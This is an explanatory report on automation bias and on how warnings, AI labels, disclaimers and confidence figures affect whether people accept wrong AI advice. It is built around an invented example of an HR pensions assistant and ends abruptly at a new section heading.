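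After the first experiment, the researchers replaced the live model with wrong answers it had given earlier. The second, third and fourth experiments also let participants choose whether to see the advice, and the fifth showed it automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These are the shares of questions people declined to answer.

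| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with AI got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, these participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

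Under these payment rules, a question is worth answering only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, paid participants without AI answered 33% of the questions correctly and 46% wrongly, and lost an average of 1.3 cents a question. Those with AI answered 17% correctly and 81% wrongly, and lost about 6.4 cents a question.

Contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues expected, AI did not weaken the effect of the payments on people's willingness to decline questions. In the fourth experiment, where a reminder of the payment accompanied every question, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. Payment also reduced the number of questions on which people requested advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. The AI still had a much larger effect than the money.

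Asking the AI was reasonable given what participants could know. The researchers argue that such behaviour can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that this model was very poor at film details. Someone who has found chatbots generally reliable might reasonably expect a right answer. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

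The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. Without AI, people got more than a quarter of the questions right, so on roughly 18 questions in every 100 the advice must have replaced an answer they would otherwise have got right. Some people presumably remembered the film but followed the advice anyway. Payment made people more accurate although the advice stayed the same, which suggests that they could sometimes tell when to ignore it but tried less hard when they weren't paid.

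The drop in "I don't know" answers may matter more to an employer than it does with film questions. An officer who has no assistant and is unsure about a pension rule sends the employee to the pensions team. If an answer is already on her screen, she may pass that on instead, and the pensions team will never hear of the question.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, the deliberate use of a tool for part of a task, such as a calculator for long division.

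The experiment used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

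In the first of three experiments, 121 people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with AI solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People with AI were also more confident than those without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of the advice was wrong.

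The 79.8% overstates how often the AI misled people, because many would have reached the same wrong answer alone. People without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. A rough estimate of the AI's effect assumes that participants who didn't consult it did as well as people without it. On that assumption, those who consulted it and received a wrong answer solved only about 19% of the puzzles, 27 points below the 45.8% that people solved alone. So the AI turned a success into a failure in about 27 of every 100 such cases, and in most of the other cases where people followed it, they would have failed anyway. The true effect may be smaller, because people who struggle with puzzles may be more likely to consult an AI.

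A loss of 27 points is still serious, particularly since nobody had to use the AI. But the experiment recorded only people's answers, not how much they thought before giving them. Someone who worked on a puzzle for two minutes, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw ChatGPT give the same answer would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of cases with wrong advice as surrender across their three experiments, and that figure includes people who reached the same wrong answer by their own reasoning.

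### Evidence that people keep their own judgement

Other trials have found that doctors make too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes one in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than people usually give advice. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It is strongest among highly trained experts.

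Evidence from working hospitals is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two thirds of the patients talked to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If doctors copied these reports, their notes should have differed from notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot. A program used to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant difference in any of five parts of the notes, including diagnoses and treatment plans.

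Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct copying, but the test could have missed a lot of copying. If the chatbot usually reached the same diagnosis the doctor would have, copying it would barely change the notes. The reports agreed with the doctors' notes on 66.7% of diagnoses and openly conflicted with them in only a few per cent of cases. In most of the other cases, the doctors had left that part of the notes blank. The trial also included no planted errors, so it had no set of wrong suggestions for doctors to accept or reject.

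The doctors spent about 15 seconds on each report and reduced their consultations from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 identified its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. The suggestions therefore probably influenced some decisions, perhaps for the better. However, the trial makes it unlikely that wholesale copying changed what doctors wrote.

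Research on AI systems that explain their recommendations is just as divided. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies. Some researchers found that users sided with the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no automation bias. They disagreed about specialists such as clinicians even when the systems worked in the same way, by making one recommendation for the person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflicting results to poorly described tasks, tasks stripped of their context and too little testing with the intended users. Specialists can often decide from the raw data, which gives them grounds for rejecting advice. They may therefore show less bias on realistic work than volunteers do on puzzles, but the results are too contradictory for employers to rely on this.

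### Planted errors and rare errors

The experiments that found the strongest effects also used very poor advice. It was wrong for 30% of the mammograms, half of the cases that one group of Qazi's physicians saw, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial with 72 physicians, also had errors in three of six cases. A well-tested assistant may give a wrong answer to only one question in a hundred, so these experiments may be of little use to its owners.

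Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough cases to study. The 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms each, which gave 1,080 ratings in total. If 1% of the suggestions had been wrong, the experiment would have produced only about 11 cases. A high error rate lets researchers estimate how often people accept a wrong answer when they see one, but it isn't meant to estimate how often this happens at work.

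The overall loss of accuracy in an experiment depends on how often the tool is wrong, so it can't be applied to a better tool. Suppose that officers accept 80% of the assistant's wrong answers. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, they will accept 400 errors, and if 1% are wrong, they will accept 8. The acceptance rate might still apply to a better tool if people respond to rare errors much as they do to common ones.

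People may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. An officer who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one, and this complacency grows with trust. If so, the experiments understate the problem, because participants who noticed several bad answers in an hour had good reason to become suspicious.

Participants mostly failed to notice how often the advice was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they may have behaved as they would with an ordinary chatbot that is usually right. If so, their acceptance rate could be a fair guide to how people behave with a better tool. However, the experiment used few puzzles and wasn't designed to compare a good adviser with a bad one. Marcoccia and colleagues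 say that nobody has tested whether people give up answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. None of these experiments settles whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

A more accurate tool will usually lead to fewer bad decisions, even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. In another invented case, the assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and officers catch half of the errors, so 5% of answers are wrong and uncaught. A new version gets 1% wrong, and the officers, who now seldom see an error, catch only a tenth of them. That leaves 0.9% of answers wrong and uncaught. The new version would be worse only if the officers had caught more than 91% of the old version's errors.

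But the officers' checking has become nearly worthless. They now find one error in every 1,000 answers they read. If a single wrong answer could cost someone a large part of their pension, the employer can't justify relying on the assistant by saying that a person reviews everything.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening offers some evidence from a tool with a realistic error rate. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologists miss may be diagnosed before the next screening, so a large increase in errors of omission should have raised the number of such cancers. The trial recorded 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Some radiologists may still have deferred to the AI when it was wrong, but any losses were too small to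 cancel out its benefits. This result concerns a specialised image-reading system in a carefully organised programme, and it does not justify the same confidence in a language model that answers questions about pensions.

### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, long experience offered partial protection, and pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their own estimates relied less on the AI. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared how primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong.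 The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong.

The relevant expertise is knowledge of the subject, and even that didn't fully protect the physicians in Qazi's study from following wrong advice. At the employer, a pensions officer is most likely to notice a wrong figure, while the product's intended user, an employee asking about her own contribution, is least likely to.

Time pressure has inconsistent effects on how much people rely on automated advice. When Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of the images, the pathologists abandoned correct answers no more often than without it, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. These participants followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit, although they solved fewer puzzles overall. Some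 earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less. People in a hurry may accept the first answer on the screen, or they may decide they have no time to consult the system.

The effect of workload is also unclear. Researchers in aviation and other technical fields linked automation bias mainly to people doing several jobs at once, because someone watching several displays can't check each one properly. But later studies found it in people with a single task. Ziadeh and Knoche note that overloaded users may either accept whatever the AI recommends or stop using it because it adds to their work, and that nobody yet understands why people do one rather than the other. An employer that measures only how often busy officers use the assistant could mistake either reaction for good judgement.

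The difficulty of checking may explain why the bias also appears in single tasks. An officer can check an answer in seconds against a one-page policy article open beside it. But if the answer combines three articles with an employee's salary history, she has to redo the whole calculation to check it, and doing that every time would leave her little reason to use the assistant. The film questions were an extreme case, since a participant could hardly watch the film again to find the colour of a uniform. A team should therefore expect users to accept answers uncritically more often where the assistant saves the most work.

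People also take more care when they are accountable for the result. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced both their over-reliance on automation and their errors of commission. Shaw and Nave's third experiment found a similar effect from payment and feedback. They paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed more of the correct advice, so they had become better at telling good answers from bad, not just more suspicious. But when the AI was wrong, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% for people with the same incentives and no AI.

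The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and an HR desk may offer neither. If an officer passes on a wrong pension figure, the mistake may surface years later. Nobody will trace it back to the assistant's answer, so the officer won't learn that the assistant is weak on part-time contracts.

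## General warnings and notices that the user is dealing with AI

An employer whose tests show that its assistant is weak on part-time contracts could tell the officer so. Most organisations give users a vaguer warning, such as OpenAI's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A general warning takes almost no effort to add, and the team doesn't need to know where its system fails. Blanchard and colleagues list it among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but found that it had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

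### What has to happen before a decision changes

A notice can tell users that they are dealing with AI, that the system can make mistakes, or that it often fails at questions like theirs. Suppose again that the assistant has wrongly told the employee returning for three days a week that her pension contribution will stay at £3,200 a year. Any of these messages could help her avoid the error, but only if she notices the message, believes it applies to the answer she was given and responds usefully.

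| Message | What she must notice | What she must believe | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | The label | AI is less reliable on pensions than an HR officer | Work out that the figure needs checking, and how |
| "It can make mistakes" | A line that looks the same under every answer | This answer may be one of the mistakes | Find a source other than the outdated article |
| "It often gets part-time pensions wrong" | The line, and that it describes her | The assistant still has this weakness | Ask the pensions desk |

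A notice fails to help some employees at each step between seeing it and correcting an error. As an example with invented numbers, if 60% of employees notice the line, half of those think it concerns the answer in front of them, and half of those find the right figure, the notice leads employees to correct 15% of the errors.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that tested a warning discrediting AI as a source. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that AI had written.

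### Labels that identify AI

The notice "this is an AI" gives no information about accuracy, so its effect depends on what readers already think of AI. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 people in Germany the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.11 and the scientist's at 5.64. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because people often assume machines are more objective.

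That information was accurate, so trusting it less did not help readers. A useful label would lower belief in false text without lowering belief in true text. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested whether a label does this by asking 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight social-media posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all eight, four from correct information and four from debunked rumours. Randomly selected posts carried a red line at the top identifying them as AI-generated.

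The label had the opposite effect. It lowered the rating of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and, by the paper's estimates, raised the rating of false ones by about 0.7. This eliminated the gap of about 0.8 points by which readers had rated unlabeled true posts above false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that some readers take "AI" as a sign of objectivity, which helps false claims that sound factual, while true explanations lose the authority of a human expert. On one of the two topics, the label raised ratings of false posts less among people who disliked AI, but it still raised them.

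An effect this large and odd needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. It comes from eight posts, and most earlier studies of labels on scientific and health information found that the labels lowered readers' ratings. Reading a stranger's post also differs from asking an employer's assistant a question. Still, the result is a good reason not to count an AI label as a warning.

### Warnings that the system can make mistakes

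Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After a student chose one, the screen showed an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, and the student could switch. One randomly chosen group also saw OpenAI's warning, prominently displayed. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

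The paper's title overstates its result. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of switching in the two groups, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without a warning, that interval corresponds to roughly 8% to 32% switching with one. The trial found no effect, but it could not rule out a large one in either direction.

It also left little room for the warning to have an effect. Students already ignored the advice about 85% of the time, so a warning could hardly lower their reliance much further. The researchers also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so there was no clearly wrong advice for students to catch. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. That may be a sign of more careful thinking, but the difference narrowly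 missed statistical significance.

Bo and colleagues got a more encouraging result on one of their two tasks, which used law-school questions and jars of beans. About 100 people saw plain advice from GPT-4o, and three other groups of about that size saw it with one change each. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the model might lack information about the user's full situation. Another group saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model had given them a low probability. The third group saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. About half of the advice on the law-school questions was wrong, and people responded to it as follows.

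| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. Highlighting and withholding the answer each made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject some right advice. The disclaimer was also the only condition in which people's confidence rose less after they adopted wrong advice than after they adopted right advice.

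In the task with jars of beans, none of the changes significantly improved the ratio. The disclaimer made people move less towards the advice on average, but didn't make them significantly better at judging when to move. Withholding the final figure did more harm. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed 67% of the helpful advice instead of 91%, perhaps because they didn't want to do the sum.

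Even the law-school result is uncertain. There were 36 comparisons with plain advice across the two tasks, and chance alone would make about two of them look significant. The disclaimer's ratio of 1.62 was barely significant and the ratio of 1.54 for a withheld answer narrowly missed significance, so there is little reason to treat them differently. None of the changes significantly affected how many law-school questions people finally got right.

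Greussing and colleagues also tested a disclaimer. They asked 508 people to read a chat about sunscreen, and told some of them that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer made no meaningful difference to how trustworthy, credible or objective people found the chatbot. Their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. Many participants had not taken in the message, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the data sources, but excluding them did not change the result. The chat was accurate and nobody had to make a decision, so this is only weak evidence about how people treat wrong advice.

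By contrast, an older experiment on conversational assistants, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, found that people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, according to Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. This may be partly because a spoken warning is harder to skip than small print.

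### Why the experiments disagree

The warnings differed in wording. Bo and colleagues told people to verify the answer, gave a reason and made the warning part of the advice. OpenAI's warning states a general fact and leaves readers to decide what is "important". More direct wording may well help, but it can't explain why the same warning worked on law-school questions but not on the bean task.

Baseline trust can't explain that either. It probably explains some of what Kıyak and colleagues found, because a disclaimer can't do much to reduce reliance among students who already follow so little advice. Bo and colleagues' participants, by contrast, followed 56% of the wrong advice on law-school questions when it came without a disclaimer. But they relied on unhelpful advice about the beans at least as much, moving more than halfway towards it 61% of the time, so the disclaimer had plenty of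 room to reduce reliance there too.

The type of task is a better explanation for the different results. People can check the answer to a logic question by rereading the text on the screen, which contains everything they need. They can't count the beans in a photograph when most are hidden, and the medical students had no single correct diagnosis to find. On this view, a warning makes people more careful in general, but helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only when they can check. This fits the evidence, but it is still a hypothesis because only Bo and colleagues tested the same warning on two tasks.

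Habituation, the weakening of people's response to something they meet repeatedly without consequence, may also have contributed. Hospital staff, for example, stop reacting to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The medical students had probably seen OpenAI's line many times before the trial, while the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment was new to its readers.

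Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect in long-term use, and suggest that it suits new or occasional users best. They didn't measure this. Their participants typically finished in about ten minutes, and the medical students saw three cases. An employee who asks the assistant two questions a week will see the same line about a hundred times a year. If people get used to notices as they do to alarms, a fixed notice will achieve little more than it did in these short experiments.

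### Naming the questions that the system gets wrong

A notice under every answer also gives the user no information about any particular answer. In the invented test of the employer's assistant, 2 of 200 leave answers and 30 of 200 pension answers were wrong. Suppose part-time staff asked 80 of the pension questions and received 24 of the 30 wrong answers. The team could then show its notice under every answer, under all pension answers, or only under pension answers to part-time staff.

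| Notice appears under | Answers with a notice | Wrong answers among them | Share of notices on a wrong answer | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 400 | 32 | 8% | 100% |
| Pension answers | 200 | 30 | 15% | 94% |
| Part-time pension answers | 80 | 24 | 30% | 75% |

The narrowest notice misses eight errors, but an employee who sees it has a good reason to stop, and 320 answers no longer carry a warning that people would learn to ignore.

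Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested notices of this kind on 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone and others saw the answers of a simulated AI, which the researchers described as 90% accurate. In each task, the researchers made the AI only 40% accurate on one type of item and 20% accurate on another. Another group also saw a notice on those items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

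On the review and bird tasks, people who saw these lines did significantly better than people without AI, whereas people who saw only the AI's answers did not. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any task between AI users who saw the lines and those who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues credit the descriptions with better error verification and more appropriate reliance in all three areas, which is more than Cabrera and colleagues found. With about 25 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

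The results for particular items are more useful to a product team. The AI often confused two species of woodpecker. People who saw only its answers did worse on these birds than people without AI, and the added line removed this difference. On satellite images, people were correct about 90% of the time on their own and needed no prompting to spot the AI's errors.

On hotel reviews, the line did not improve people's answers to the items it appeared on. A review is either genuine or fake, so people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of an AI that is right 20% of the time. They evidently didn't reason that way, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect that they didn't know whether to override the AI. The researchers recommend keeping such descriptions short, including an action for the user to take, and limiting them to common or serious failures.

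### Disclaimers inside medical answers

Some models include a warning in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, and in an average of 12.4% of answers from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

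The paper reports that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the later figure doesn't match the paper's detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays, and the published rates for the four models from 2025 average about 10%, which would make the decline much smaller.

The fall in disclaimers doesn't show that the answers became less cautious, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues put 227 questions from real patients to four models and found that 97% of the 908 answers recommended consulting a professional. Grok 3 did so explicitly or urgently in 89% of its answers. All four models also gave more urgent advice when the question was more urgent. For a patient with chest pain, "go to the emergency department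 now" is more useful than "I am not a doctor", because the patient can act on it.

Later results vary too much to show a clear trend. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers on all 25 written questions about back pain and on none of the five that came with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues had found hardly any in later versions of the same model. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this variation. No one seems to have repeated Sharma and colleagues' test on the flagship models of late 2026.

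Companies have begun to invite medical questions. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health encourages users to upload their medical information, and Anthropic soon followed with Claude for Healthcare.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer makes sense, but users who see one in every answer may start to ignore it. Disclaimers are also a poor warning if they appear no more often on harmful answers than on safe ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

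These rates matter more directly to organisations that build their own products. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the developer interface, which doesn't show the small print found in a chat app. An employer that connects its assistant to a model this way can't count on any warning unless it writes one.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure that users know, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty applies regardless of the system's risk class. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, but not with this one.

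The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* notes that the European Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. An employer that calls its assistant "Sam from HR" shouldn't assume that everyone knows it is a program.

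Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August. These marks are for detection software and need not be visible to the employee who reads the answer. The law requires the label, which has the least to do with accuracy, but Article 50 does not oblige a chatbot's provider to warn users about mistakes, so such warnings are left to the organisation.

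Some American states go further. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities to add a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. In Utah, a business must disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals there must disclose it unprompted in high-risk exchanges, such as personalised medical or financial advice. California's rule fits the experiments best because it gives the patient something to do next.

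### What a notice does not excuse

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow claims for completed trips, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

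Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

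The sum was small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not base its decision on a warning about mistakes, so the case does not settle whether a clear one would have helped the airline. But a link to the correct policy was not enough to protect the airline, and small print such as "check important info" helps the customer even less than a link.

Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that AI had invented, treating these as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material.

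An organisation can also undermine its warning with its advertising. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay for advertising its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer. An employer creates a milder version of the same problem if it introduces its assistant to staff as "your pensions expert" and then prints "can make mistakes" underneath.

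### A new notice for the employer's assistant

Suppose the small print under each answer currently reads: "This assistant uses AI and can make mistakes. Check important information." The team could replace it with two notices. The first message of every conversation would begin:

> You are chatting with an AI assistant, not a member of the HR team.

Under any pension answer that concerns part-time work, the employee would also see:

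> In our last test, 24 of 80 answers about part-time pensions were wrong. Before you change your hours or contributions, ask the pensions desk (extension 4410) to confirm this figure.

Each phrase is there for a reason.

- "An AI assistant, not a member of the HR team" does what Article 50 requires, where it applies. It stands apart from the warning because "AI" is not a reliable sign of error to every reader.
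- "In our last test" makes it clear that the warning describes this assistant and does not repeat a caution that applies to all AI.
- "24 of 80" gives the employee a way to judge the risk. "Can make mistakes" would be equally true of an assistant that was wrong once in a thousand answers.
- "Part-time pensions" lets the employee who is returning for three days a week recognise her own case, and spares full-time colleagues a warning that doesn't concern them.
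- "Before you change your hours or contributions" names the point at which an error becomes expensive. Someone who is merely curious can read on.
- "Ask the pensions desk (extension 4410)" sends her to a person rather than back to the outdated article.
- "To confirm this figure" keeps the request small enough for a short call.

Answers about leave would carry no warning, because a warning would be a false alarm 99 times out of 100. If the employer's lawyers want a general statement about errors, the team can put it on the help page.

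Because nearly a third of these answers are wrong, the team might decide to stop the assistant from answering questions about part-time pensions until someone corrects the article. If the team instead keeps the notice until then, it should show the notice to a random half of the employees who ask such questions, and count how many in each half call the pensions desk and how many wrong figures the desk catches. Once the article is correct and a new test confirms the improvement, the team should remove the notice so that staff don't learn to ignore the next one.

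## Confidence, explanations and sources shown with an answer

The notice about part-time pensions would appear under 80 answers, 56 of them right. An employee who reads it learns that the assistant often gets this kind of question wrong, but not whether the answer she received is wrong. Many products therefore add a cue that varies from answer to answer, such as a confidence figure, a hedge like "I'm not sure, but", an explanation or a link to a source. Such a cue can help only if it differs between right and wrong answers and people draw the right conclusion from it.

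### When confidence is calibrated

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

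Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the employer's assistant had attached a confidence figure to each of the 200 pension answers in the team's test. Both the test and the figures are invented.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 120 | 108 | 90% | 8 points |
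| 80% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 5 points |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |

The error is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap. Here the model is underconfident in the middle group and overconfident in the other two. The top group is the most worrying because 12 wrong answers there are shown with 98% confidence.

A low calibration error doesn't make the figure useful. If the assistant showed "85%" under every pension answer, its error would be zero, since 170 of the 200 answers were right, but the figure wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. It would also mislead the employee who is moving to three days a week, because answers about part-time pensions were right only 70% of the time (56 of 80). The other pension answers were right 95% of the time (114 of 120), so 85% is too high for one group and too low for the other,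 and the two gaps cancel out in the average. A team should calculate the error separately for each kind of question and check that wrong answers tend to get lower figures than right ones.

### Where the figure comes from

The method that needs the least computation multiplies the probabilities that the model already computes for each token, which gives the probability of the exact text. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this may not be what users mean by uncertainty, because they want to know how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, a model might give a probability of 50% to "£1,920", 30% to "1,920 pounds" and 20% to "£3,200". The answer "£1,920" is then scored at 50%, although the model gives that amount 80% in total.

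Asking the same question several times avoids this problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collect extra answers and have a second model check whether each one contradicts the original. The confidence is 1 minus the share of contradictions, so if two of ten extra answers contradict the original, it is 0.8. This method compares meanings rather than exact words, but it requires ten extra answers and ten comparisons per question, which is a lot for a busy help desk.

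A team can also ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. This takes almost no extra work. But the model generates its stated confidence in the same way as any other text, and that confidence may not match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers.

All three methods would probably miss the error caused by the outdated pension article. If the search keeps returning that article, the model will give the wrong figure of £3,200 a high probability, repeat it ten times out of ten and report that it is sure. Comparing repeated answers can expose mistakes, such as guesses, only if they vary from one answer to the next.

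### Whether hedging words match the model's confidence

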